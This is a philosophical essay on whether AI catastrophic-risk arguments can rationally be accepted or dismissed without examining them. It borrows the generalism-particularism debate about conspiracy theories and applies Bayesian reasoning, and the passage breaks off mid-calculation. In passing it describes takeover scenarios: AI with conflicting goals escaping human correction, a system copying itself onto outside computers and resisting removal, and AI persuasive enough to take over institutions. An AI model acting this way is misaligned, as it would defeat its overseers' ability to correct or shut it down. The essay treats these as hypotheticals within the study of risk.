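# Accepting or dismissing AI catastrophic-risk arguments as a class

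## The question and the attitudes it concerns

An AI-risk argument concludes that advanced artificial intelligence poses a serious chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have put forward many such arguments, and many people hold a view on all of them without examining any. Blanket scepticism means doubting every AI-risk argument on grounds that do not depend on its content. Blanket acceptance means endorsing the arguments, or the conclusion they share, also on grounds that do not depend on their content. Whether either attitude can be rational is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers already debate a similar question about conspiracy theories. Generalists think one can rationally assess such theories as a class, while particularists think one must assess each on its own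 evidence.

Suppose two people, Ruth and Colin, have read none of the arguments. Ruth calls AI doom science fiction, while Colin believes in it because famous scientists do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used Ruth's phrase in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). The American senator Bernie Sanders reasoned somewhat like Colin in remarks that appear in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and asked whether people shouldn't do everything in their power to prevent what such scientists fear. Huang and Sanders presumably know more about the subject than Ruth and Colin do. Ruth and Colin are useful examples because they know so little that any justification for their views has to come from outside the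 arguments.

Many people are probably in a similar position. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. In a Politico survey of 2,064 adults that The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Few of these respondents can have worked through the literature. Politics may also influence their attitudes. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals has risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while concern among conservatives has barely changed (45 per cent then, 44 now). Both groups lived through the same AI progress and could have read the same arguments, so something else probably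 explains some of the gap.

Whether Ruth and Colin are rational depends on their basis for what they say, and the same words can have a decent basis or none. Ruth might have heard dozens of confident predictions of doom and watched them all fail, or the idea might only remind her of a film. Colin might have good reason to think that these scientists are reliable on this kind of question, or he might just be impressed by a Nobel Prize.

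### The argument they have not read

In its plainest form the core argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will become very powerful, able to outdo people at most of the things that keep people in charge of their own affairs.
2. The goals of these systems may conflict with human goals.
3. People may fail to correct the systems, because they notice the conflict too late or can no longer switch the systems off.

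If all three hold, there is a serious chance of catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a stronger two-premise version, on which AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. They sort the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. Their definition of existential risk covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They reserve "catastrophe" for the weaker case in which AI kills millions or more. As they note, the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability, so two people who quote different percentages may have different disasters in mind.

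The word "may" in the second and third premises matters. Suppose someone thinks the first premise has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the second a 40 per cent chance if the first is true, and the third a 25 per cent chance if the other two are. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though this person doesn't expect one and doesn't think any of the premises more likely than not.

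Other arguments reach the same conclusion. In misuse, a person or group, such as a terrorist organisation, deliberately uses a powerful AI system to do enormous harm. In racing, companies or states skimp on safety because each fears that a rival will get there first. In gradual loss of control, people hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI systems until they cannot take it back, without any single moment of revolt. The public seems to worry more about misuse than rebellion. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. If "science fiction" for Ruth means robots that turn on their makers, her remark does not address misuse.

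### Credence and kinds of evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is a bit more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain.

A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. On an ordinary evening, before the smoke alarm sounds, a householder's credence that the kitchen is on fire might be 1 in 1,000.

Then the alarm goes off. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable this evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire and on 1 per cent of evenings without one (burnt toast, mostly), the ratio is 95. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, gives the new odds:

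odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The householder started with odds of 1 to 999 and now has odds of 95 to 999, or a credence of about 9 per cent. The kitchen is probably fine, but the householder should still get up and look.

First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true. For a driver looking for the road to the coast, a signpost is first-order evidence. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone, including oneself, has assessed the first-order evidence. If the driver has already misread two signposts that day, those mistakes are higher-order evidence. They should make the driver less sure of having read the third sign correctly, even though they contain no information about where the coast is.

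For AI risk, first-order evidence includes how AI systems behave in tests and how fast their abilities grow. The past accuracy of the people who interpret those facts is higher-order evidence. Ruth and Colin have almost no first-order evidence, so they have to rely on their priors and what they know about other people's judgement, or their own.

### Four ways to dismiss an argument, and four to accept it

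"Dismissing" an argument can mean four different things, and each has a counterpart on the accepting side.

1. Starting from a low prior: Ruth thinks catastrophe very unlikely before she hears the argument. The counterpart is starting from a high prior.
2. Refusing to update: Ruth hears the argument and her credence stays where it was. The counterpart is updating on sight, as Colin does if he moves towards the conclusion whenever somebody offers an argument for it, without checking whether the argument is any good.
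3. Declining to spend time: Ruth doesn't read the argument, or stops halfway. The counterpart is giving it time, money or work.
4. Asserting that the conclusion is false. The counterpart is asserting that it is true.

The fourth sense is easy to misread because the conclusion is itself about a chance. "AI will not wipe us out" is a different claim from "there is no serious chance that AI will wipe us out", and a person who puts the chance at 5 per cent might casually say the first while rejecting the second. Likewise, the 17 per cent in the Politico survey who think destruction almost certain hold a much stronger view than the core argument requires.

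A reason for one of these attitudes isn't necessarily a reason for another. For example, a low prior is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but not to ignore that evidence when it arrives. The householder had a very low prior and still had to update by a factor of nearly ninety.

Refusing to update can also be reasonable. A good barrister will make a persuasive case for whichever side is paying, so the persuasiveness of the speech has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should move the jury very little. A ratio of 1 leaves a credence unchanged. If Colin starts at 30 per cent and decides that he can't trust his reaction to clever arguments, he should stay at 30 per cent rather than drop to zero, because being unable to evaluate an argument is not a reason to think its conclusion is false.

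Whether an argument is worth reading depends on how likely its conclusion is, what is at stake, and what the reading could change. A nurse on night shifts may fully accept the case for AI risk and still reasonably stop reading about it, because nothing she learned would change what she does. Conversely, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* compares looking into AI risk to volunteering for an election campaign. Volunteers rarely swing the result, and people may doubt that campaigning is worth the effort for that reason, but nobody dismisses it out of hand just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. If the comparison holds, it is a reason to look into AI risk, but it doesn't make catastrophe more likely.

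Asserting falsehood takes more support than the other attitudes, and public dismissals tend to overreach when they do it. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports Huang giving a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030 and suspecting the AI leaders who warn of catastrophe of hidden motives. Even if he is right about the motives, they don't change the risk. A man who sells smoke alarms has a motive to warn people about house fires, so his customers should discount his warnings, but his motive doesn't make fires less likely. To justify a probability near zero, Huang needs first-order reasons to think catastrophe unlikely. Taken literally, a credence of zero would also mean that no evidence could ever change his mind, since odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. He probably means "negligible". In the same interview he called concerns about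 AI safety legitimate, and TechSpot reports him conceding that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful or the fearful view entirely.

Sanders's question expresses acceptance in the third sense. Sanders demands action because the scientists are concerned, but does not claim that the catastrophe will happen.

The existing literature on AI-risk scepticism makes a coarser distinction. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates denialists, who dismiss the idea that the dangers exist, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Denial in this sense is roughly the fourth attitude and scepticism is roughly a low credence, with no separate category for someone who simply has other priorities. Yampolskiy's earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), counts people who accept the science but fail to act on it as implicit deniers, which seems too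 harsh on the nurse. Both papers aim to correct the sceptics, so they say little about when a dismissal might be reasonable.

### Rational is not the same as true

A belief is rational if it fits the evidence a person has and true if it fits the facts, so a belief can be rational but false, or true but irrational. A doctor who sees a healthy young patient with an ordinary headache and sends him home with painkillers has acted rationally. If the patient turns out to be the one in many thousands who has a tumour, the doctor was wrong but not unreasonable. A colleague who diagnoses a tumour in every headache would be right about that patient but would deserve no credit for it. Similarly, Ruth could be rational even if humanity suffers a catastrophe, and Colin could be right by luck.

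Events may settle less than people hope. Suppose someone is evenly split between Huang's view that there is no chance of the world ending by 2030 and a rival view that puts the chance at 10 per cent. If the world reaches 2031 intact, that outcome was certain on Huang's view and 90 per cent likely on the rival view. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the person should shift to about 53 to 47 in favour of Huang's view. A catastrophe would be decisive, but it might leave no survivors to revise their beliefs.

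### The grounds people give

Some critics of AI-risk arguments address their content. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyzes several popular objections philosophically, and a reader has to follow the reasoning to judge them. Ruth and Colin need grounds they can use without doing that. Six such grounds come up often, and each has one version for accepting the arguments as a class and another for dismissing them.

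| Ground | As a reason to dismiss | As a reason to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to conspiracy theories | AI doom looks like a conspiracy theory or an apocalyptic cult | Its critics look like people who deny climate change |
| Track record | Past predictions of doom, and past predictions about AI, failed | AI keeps doing things that sceptics thought impossible |
| Distrust of clever arguments | A long chain of ifs can make anything seem plausible | Reassuring arguments can be clever too, and people want to believe them |
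| Motives | Warnings bring companies publicity, investment and helpful rules | Reassurance protects the profits of people who build and sell AI |
| Expert opinion | Some leading AI scientists see no danger | Other leading AI scientists see a great deal |
| Stakes | Scaring people away from AI does serious harm of its own | Even a small chance of extinction deserves attention |

People do argue in these ways. The science writer Philip Ball says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Yampolskiy likens denial of AI risk to climate change denial, and compares AI developers who play down the danger to the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He also records the complaint of Michael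 Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of contingencies, so the failure of any one would prevent the catastrophe.

Experts disagree publicly, so if Colin defers to famous scientists, he has to say which ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by AI experts and public figures, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

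Both sides also question each other's motives. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, told an audience in New Delhi that talk of wiping out humanity gets companies publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful and helps persuade regulators to block free rival models. Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) describes an exchange in which Huang objected that a claim does not become scientific because a scientist makes it, and Hinton suggested that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Hinton also argued that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, which is a reason to doubt Huang's estimate of zero and not to put too much trust in Hinton's own estimate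 of 10 to 20 per cent.

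## Generalism and particularism

The terms "generalism" and "particularism" come from the philosophy of conspiracy theories, a field that began with a criticism of Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought few plots succeed, because things rarely turn out as anyone intended, and that social scientists should study unintended consequences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these remarks filled only a few pages and drew no critical discussion until 1995.

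In *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995), Charles Pigden of the University of Otago agreed with Popper that it is false that everything that happens in society results from a successful conspiracy, but said that nobody believes this. Even a paranoid politician who sees plots everywhere tries to foil them, and so must think that plots can fail. Popper's argument also doesn't show that conspiracies are rare, because failed conspiracies are still conspiracies. Examples include Watergate and the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots in the reign of Elizabeth I. Pigden concluded that Popper gives people no reason to presume that a particular conspiracy theory is false.

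People often talk as though Popper had discredited conspiracy theories in general. During the Spycatcher trial in New South Wales, a lawyer suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, the British Cabinet Secretary, that the government had let a friendly writer publish a book about an embarrassing intelligence affair so that someone it trusted would break the story. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks the lawyer's claim was probably true, and that the phrase only works as a rebuttal if listeners already presume that conspiracy theories are false. *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique* (2022) replies that Popper was not criticizing belief in conspiracy theories in Pigden's sense. That may clear Popper, but it doesn't justify using the label as Armstrong did.

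Buenting and Taylor (2010) named the two sides of the dispute in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*. They define generalism as the view that "the rationality of conspiracy theories can be assessed without considering particular conspiracy theories", and add that on this view "conspiratorial thinking qua conspiracy thinking is itself irrational". Particularism is the view that the rationality of conspiracy theories cannot be assessed without looking at the evidence for and against particular ones.

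Their definition of generalism contains two separable claims, one about assessment and one about irrationality. The claim about assessment allows a favourable or an unfavourable verdict. For example, a traveller who trusts every station's departure boards without checking any of them against the trains is a generalist about departure boards, with a favourable view of them. Only the claim about irrationality requires an unfavourable verdict. The claim about assessment is the useful one for AI risk, because under it Colin can be a generalist as easily as Ruth.

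### Why most philosophers became particularists

Particularism became the majority view among philosophers who write about conspiracy theories, largely because of how they define the term. M R. X. Dentith of Beijing Normal University counts "any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause" as a conspiracy theory. That covers explanations of Watergate, the Al Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001, and even a surprise party. Some of these explanations are true, so believing a conspiracy theory can't always be irrational. *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* (Dentith and Tsapos 2024) defends this broad definition by arguing that researchers who want to know what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories can't start from a definition that assumes something is.

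Particularists also worry about the effects of dismissal. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, Pigden describes the conventional wisdom as the view that people should neither believe nor investigate conspiracy theories. He thinks a policy of never believing them would be a "political disaster". If everyone followed it, conspirators would have little to fear from being accused.

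Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalism "tells us what to think before we’ve thought about it". This complaint seems too broad, because everyone has some credence in a claim before examining it, just as a householder has some credence that there is a fire before the smoke alarm goes off. The complaint applies only to people whose initial view is hard to change.

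It is unclear how much weight the majority deserves. Clarke, in *Two problems with the generalist-particularist distinction in the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theory*, recalls that only six analytic philosophers had published on the subject by 2006, so the early consensus was among very few people. Keith Harris, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, suspects that most other philosophers share a general scepticism about conspiracy theories and find it too obvious to defend. Kurtis Hagen, a particularist who signed Dentith and Tsapos's article, says that Harris might be right, but that those philosophers may not have thought about the matter carefully.

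### Harris's argument from history

Harris (2022) makes probably the strongest case for generalism. He starts by separating claims about conspiracy theories, claims about the people who believe them, and claims about whether to investigate, which particularists tend to conflate. What is true of a theory may not be true of its believers. For instance, there might be good evidence for a theory that its believers have never seen, and they might believe it out of spite.

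About the theories themselves, Harris distinguishes two theses:

- Weak particularism: how one should assess a conspiracy theory depends entirely on the evidence for and against it.
- Strong particularism: weak particularism is true and, in addition, there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class.

Harris accepts weak particularism and rejects strong particularism. Car insurers take the same approach to drivers. They charge a nineteen-year-old more because nineteen-year-olds have more accidents, and lower her price after several years without a claim. They rely on evidence throughout, but some of it is about her age group as a class.

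The argument against strong particularism has three premises:

1. A conspiracy theory is a theory that alleges a conspiracy and contradicts the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities.
2. The great majority of past conspiracy theories were false.
3. Present conspiracy theories are no more likely to be true than past ones.

Harris concludes that people should consider a conspiracy theory very probably false before they look at the evidence for that theory, though they may change their minds afterward.

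An epistemic authority usually means a person or body whose judgement in a field is reliable enough for outsiders to follow. Harris uses the phrase for people with the right credentials and positions, whether or not they are reliable. He leaves out reliability because including it would make conspiracy theories probably false by definition. He also rejects Dentith's broad definition, because ordinary speakers don't call the Al Qaeda account of 11 September a conspiracy theory. On Harris's definition, a theory can stop being a conspiracy theory. The allegation that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, was spying on Americans on a large scale may have been one until the experts accepted it. Where experts are divided, an allegation that a substantial number of them support isn't a conspiracy theory.

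Critics say it can be hard to tell who the authorities are. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, accepts that people should reject conspiracy theories that conflict with genuine epistemic authorities, but objects that Harris, in another paper with a similar definition, confuses political and journalistic authorities with epistemic ones. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) adds that people can deliberately fake the look of an official account, and that such forgeries mislead experts as well as the public. Harris's argument allows for some of this, since he leaves open how reliable the authorities are, but its strength then varies by place and subject.

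Harris supports the premise about past theories by pointing to how many there have been. When the cargo ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, conspiracy theorists linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took this as a signal, because Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet. Dentith objects that the theories known to be false are those that somebody investigated, and they may not represent the rest. This objection does not apply to some of Harris's evidence. QAnon followers have variously claimed that a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods had taken Joe Biden's place. At most one of these claims can be true of any given appearance, so we can tell without investigating that most of them are false.

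A more serious problem is that stories about flags inflate the count. Thousands of them would push the share of false conspiracy theories close to 100 per cent, but they are little help in judging an accusation that a particular company hid test results from a regulator. Harris replies that one can separate the preposterous theories from the others only by looking at their details, and that his low prior applies before anyone has looked. That is true, but hardly anyone hears that something is a conspiracy theory without also hearing roughly what the theory is, and at that point a narrower class is usually a better guide.

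The premise about present theories is easier to defend. Harris modelled his argument on the pessimistic meta-induction in the philosophy of science, which holds that today's scientific theories are probably false because most earlier ones were. Defenders of science reply that science gets closer to the truth over time, so old failures are weak evidence against current theories. Harris sees little reason to think that conspiracy theories improve in this way, which seems right. For example, the theory linking the Ever Given to Hillary Clinton did not correct the mistakes of earlier conspiracy theories.

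Harris also argues that fitting the known facts is a poor sign that a conspiracy theory is true, because conspiracy theorists can make almost any fact fit. If an engineer denies that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, they can say that the engineer is part of the cover-up. Suppose that all true conspiracy theories fit the known facts and that 90 per cent of false ones do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so learning that a theory "explains everything" should barely change someone's confidence in it. This argument applies only to that kind of evidence. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the NSA are stronger evidence, because they would be very unlikely to exist if the NSA had not been spying.

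Harris considers the objection that this puts too much faith in authorities, who were very unreliable in the Soviet Union, for example. He answers that bad experts in one country don't discredit experts in another, and that people usually find out which experts were unreliable by trusting other experts, such as historians. His best answer is a comparison with nutrition science. Nutrition scientists keep changing their advice, so it may be unwise to believe whatever they recommend. But if they reject a claim about diet, that is still a good reason to doubt it, as long as nobody else is better placed to know.

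Harris also considers the worry that general scepticism would let real conspiracies go undetected. He replies that the bad consequences of doubting a claim don't make it any more probable, and that people can investigate a theory while thinking it probably false, as police officers do when they follow up an unlikely tip. This is a good reply, but in making it Harris concedes that a low prior does not by itself justify ignoring a theory.

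### Whether the dispute is about words

Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, think the two camps disagree largely because they use "conspiracy theory" differently. Particularism is trivially true if the phrase means any theory about a conspiracy, because of cases like Watergate, and generalism is trivially true if it means an unfounded one. Two people could therefore agree about which conspiracies happened and which allegations deserve a closer look, and still be in opposite camps.

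Few philosophers call themselves generalists. Buenting and Taylor listed Clarke as one, but he denies it, because his earliest work on the subject cited Watergate as a conspiracy theory that is rational to accept. Boudry and Napolitano report that he also objects to philosophers applying the distinction retroactively to discussions with a different context and different aims. They go further and would drop the distinction, asking separately what "conspiracy theory" should mean and whether bad conspiracy theories have common faults. "Lumpers" look for common faults, while "splitters" think that each bad theory goes wrong in its own way.

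Dentith and Tsapos reply that particularists argue for their definition and don't merely stipulate it. They also point out that some particularists, among them Hagen and David Coady, define conspiracy theories as contrary to an official account and still deny that this justifies a dismissive attitude. This reply is strong because Hagen and Harris mean something fairly similar by "conspiracy theory", so their disagreement about whether the class deserves suspicion is about more than the definition.

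Dentith and Tsapos are less convincing when they say that "lumper" and "splitter" are just new names for generalists and particularists. Lumping comes in degrees, and some philosophers lump only moderately. Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier, who also signed their reply, defends a "local generalism" on which certain clusters of conspiracy theories deserve suspicion. Noordhof (2025) likewise focuses on a narrower category than conspiracy theories as a whole in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*.

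Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the existing dispute is verbal and try to replace it with a real one by asking what the ordinary concept of a conspiracy theory is. They answer that conspiracy theories are theories undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, who are, roughly, people better placed to know. This definition implies generalism, because if the testimony of a person's epistemic superiors undermines a theory, that person should not believe it, whatever it is about.

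Thorpe and Kallestrup connect suspicion to the class more closely than Harris does. For Harris, it is a historical fact, which could have been otherwise, that most theories opposed to the authorities were false. For Thorpe and Kallestrup, a theory counts as a conspiracy theory only if something undermines it. This makes it harder to decide which theories belong to the class. On their definition, Armstrong could not have used the label as a rebuttal until he had shown that trustworthy people who knew better than the lawyer denied the arrangement.

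Ruth would face the same problem with the phrase "AI doom". If it covers every argument that AI is seriously dangerous, calling an argument "AI doom" doesn't show how good it is. If it covers only far-fetched arguments, she has to show that an argument is far-fetched before she can use the phrase against it.

In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith offers generalists a compromise: particularists can agree, for example, that some conspiracy theories are political propaganda and that some wrongly defy epistemic authority, as long as generalists keep the word "some". The generalists' criticisms then become useful guidelines for judging particular theories. Dentith had already granted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) that certain features of certain theories justify suspicion. From the generalist side, Patrick Stokes argues in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*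 (2018) that strict generalism is untenable, but that conspiracy theorizing is a social practice whose history gives people defeasible reasons to reject some of the theories it produces.

"Some" is a very weak word, though, because it applies whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the theories in a class are false. Someone who knows which is true should start with a very different credence in each theory. Dentith sees the difficulty, and compares the debate to a game of tennis in which each side tries to hit the burden of proof back over the net. But Dentith also says that particularists can hold their position even if "some" means "many", which leaves most of Harris's conclusion intact.

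### The dilemma for generalists

In a July 2026 conference talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) argued that Harris's kind of generalism faces a dilemma. Generalists often say they recommend only a defeasible scepticism, a view about what to think before considering a theory's merits. Dentith and Pigden argue that a claim this weak can't justify the dismissive attitude that generalists encourage, and that a claim strong enough to justify it would be false.

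The criticism of Harris has merit. He says his argument vindicates the dismissive attitude "at least to some degree", but he gives no figure for the share of conspiracy theories that are true, and he allows that people may investigate a theory while doubting it. It is therefore hard to tell how much dismissal his argument justifies.

The dilemma works well against anyone who uses a low prior as an excuse to ignore available evidence. Suppose an allegation has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and an employee then leaks documents that are 10,000 times as likely to exist if the allegation is true than if it is false. The odds move from 999 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour. Someone who still dismisses the allegation because most conspiracy theories are false is relying on a stronger claim than the one Harris defends.

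As a general argument, however, the dilemma fails. Many people receive emails from strangers about an unexpected inheritance, and nearly all of these emails are frauds. Not all are, because solicitors do occasionally write to distant relatives whom the deceased never met. People delete the emails anyway, usually without reading to the end, and tell any friend who asks that it was a scam. They would change their minds if a solicitor they knew telephoned to confirm the story. Their generalism about these emails is therefore defeasible enough to satisfy Harris, yet it still justifies them in starting with a low credence, declining to spend time on the message, and asserting that it is false.

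It is a mistake to treat "weak" as a single property. A prior can be weak in the sense that evidence can overturn it, yet still be as low as one in a million. Dentith and Pigden might answer that conspiracy theories differ from inheritance emails because more of them are true, or because missing a real conspiracy does more harm than missing a real inheritance. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the case for dismissal depend on how often claims of a given class are true and how much harm comes from missing a true one. A weak generalism might therefore justify dismissing some classes and not others.

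### The same theses about AI-risk arguments

The form of Harris's view applies to AI risk, but his argument for it does not apply directly, because its premises are about secret plots and expert consensus, and AI scientists are divided. Here, an AI-risk argument succeeds if it gives people good reason to believe that there is a serious chance of catastrophe. Under this definition, generalists and particularists can take the following positions.

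| Thesis | Sceptical form | Accepting form |
|---|---|---|
| Strong generalism | Being an AI-risk argument settles that an argument fails, whatever its content | Being an AI-risk argument settles that an argument succeeds, whatever its content |
| Weak generalism | Being an AI-risk argument justifies a low prior that it succeeds, which its content can overturn | Being an AI-risk argument justifies a high prior that it succeeds, which its content can overturn |
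| Particularism | Being an AI-risk argument is no reason for doubt, so people should reject one only for its own faults | Being an AI-risk argument is no reason for trust, so people should accept one only for its own merits |

If Ruth holds the strong sceptical thesis, she can reasonably refuse to read the arguments or update on them, because she already knows that they are all bad. She still can't assert that there is no serious chance of catastrophe, because a conclusion can be true even if every argument for it is bad. If a child predicts rain because the cat looks sad, it may still rain. To justify all four kinds of dismissal, Ruth would have to start from the claim that there is no serious chance of catastrophe, which implies that every argument to the contrary contains a mistake. She would then need a reason other than her opinion of the arguments to think that the chance is negligible.

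The reverse does not hold for Colin, because some arguments for a serious chance of catastrophe can be terrible even if that chance exists. One terrible argument is enough to refute the strong accepting thesis, so few people who think about the thesis will want to defend it. Colin doesn't need it, because a single successful argument would establish the conclusion. He could therefore sensibly be very confident that AI is dangerous and have no settled view about whether the next argument he hears is any good. If he held the strong accepting thesis, he would have to update his beliefs on hearing that argument, before evaluating it, and assert its conclusion.

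Particularists about conspiracy theories can easily answer strong scepticism by citing Watergate. AI risk has no comparable case, but strong scepticism about it is still implausible because it covers arguments that nobody has written yet. One of these might report, with good evidence, that a company's AI system has copied itself onto outside computers and is resisting all attempts to remove it. A sceptic can't know that such an argument would fail just because it is labelled an AI catastrophic-risk argument.

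Weak generalism is more defensible in both directions. Its sceptical form justifies a low prior about each argument, but never a refusal to update. It may justify not reading the arguments, but only when combined with a view about how much time and effort reading them takes and how much is at stake. The comparison with inheritance emails is weaker here, because a person who deletes a genuine one loses only some money. However low the prior about each argument, it doesn't by itself justify asserting that there is no serious chance of catastrophe. For that, Ruth would also need a low prior for the conclusion itself.

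On the accepting form, Colin has a high prior that any given argument succeeds. This usually gives him some reason to put time or money into the problem, because there is a serious chance of catastrophe if even one argument succeeds. If his prior is high enough, he also has some reason to assert the conclusion. But his prior already reflects what he knows about the class, so he shouldn't raise his credence merely because he hears another argument of the same kind.

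Particularism justifies none of the four attitudes until someone has examined an argument, after which it can justify any of them. Anyone who accepts one of the two particularist positions in the table also has reason to accept the other. If the label "AI-risk argument" is no reason to doubt an argument, it is hard to see why it would be a reason to trust one.

Ruth and Colin have read none of the arguments, so under particularism they have no basis for accepting or dismissing them. Particularism doesn't oblige them to read the arguments, because a duty to investigate is a separate claim, as Harris points out about conspiracy theories.

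A weak generalist can be hard to tell from a strong one until evidence arrives, because both will say they are open to it. Suppose Colin learns that a premise of the argument he finds most convincing is false, but he remains just as sure that the argument succeeds. He is then relying on the strong thesis, even if he denies it. Ruth is harder to classify if she reads an argument, finds no mistake in it and doesn't change her mind. She may also be a strong generalist, or she may simply doubt that she would have noticed a mistake.

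## Whether the arguments form one class

A verdict on a class of arguments applies to a particular argument only if that argument has the feature the verdict is based on. Similarly, when a carmaker recalls every car with a certain airbag, the recall covers a car because it contains that airbag, not because of its colour. AI-risk arguments share a conclusion by definition, but good and bad arguments can have the same conclusion. To dismiss or accept AI-risk arguments together, Ruth and Colin need to know what else those arguments have in common.

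### Ten arguments and their premises

The research project AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk.

| Argument | Main idea | Does AI have to be more capable than people? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare become competent enough to achieve them | Yes |
| Second species | People dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, and AI will have better ones | Yes |
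| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and so lose control of the future | Yes |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | No |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic | No |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | No |
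| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | No |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition, which can leave everyone worse off | No |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks | No |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge think there is a real chance of extinction or something similar | No |

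If someone showed that AI will never become more capable than people, three of the arguments would fail: competent non-aligned agents, second species and loss of control via inferiority. The argument from catastrophic tools would still hold, because an AI system doesn't have to know more than a virologist to help a terrorist who knows no virology.

Other objections are much narrower. AI Impacts notes, against the second species argument, that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. If this objection is good, superior intelligence may not lead to dominance in the way the argument assumes. But the objection does not answer the argument from catastrophic tools, or the worry that competition will make companies reckless.

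Nearly all the arguments assume that AI will have large effects on the world. A blanket sceptic could attack that premise, but few people deny it, and even those who think AI will turn out much like electricity accept it. Blanket scepticism faces this difficulty in general, because the premises that are easy to doubt appear in only some of the arguments.

AI Impacts warns, however, that the ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms. Even the argument from expert opinion, whose premises are about people rather than AI, presumably depends in part on the other nine, because the experts would have thought about them when forming their views.

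The list is also incomplete. One commenter who worries about AI said that none of the ten explained that worry, and mentioned the possibility of AI persuasive enough to take over institutions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "there is no standard argument to respond to". All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case. The choice is sensible, but the book is about superintelligent AI, so even a complete refutation of it would not refute the argument from catastrophic tools.

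### The chance that at least one argument is sound

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose each of the ten arguments has a 5 per cent chance of being sound.

If ten arguments are independent, learning whether one is sound does not change the probability that any other is sound. If each also has a 95 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that all ten are unsound is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is sound.

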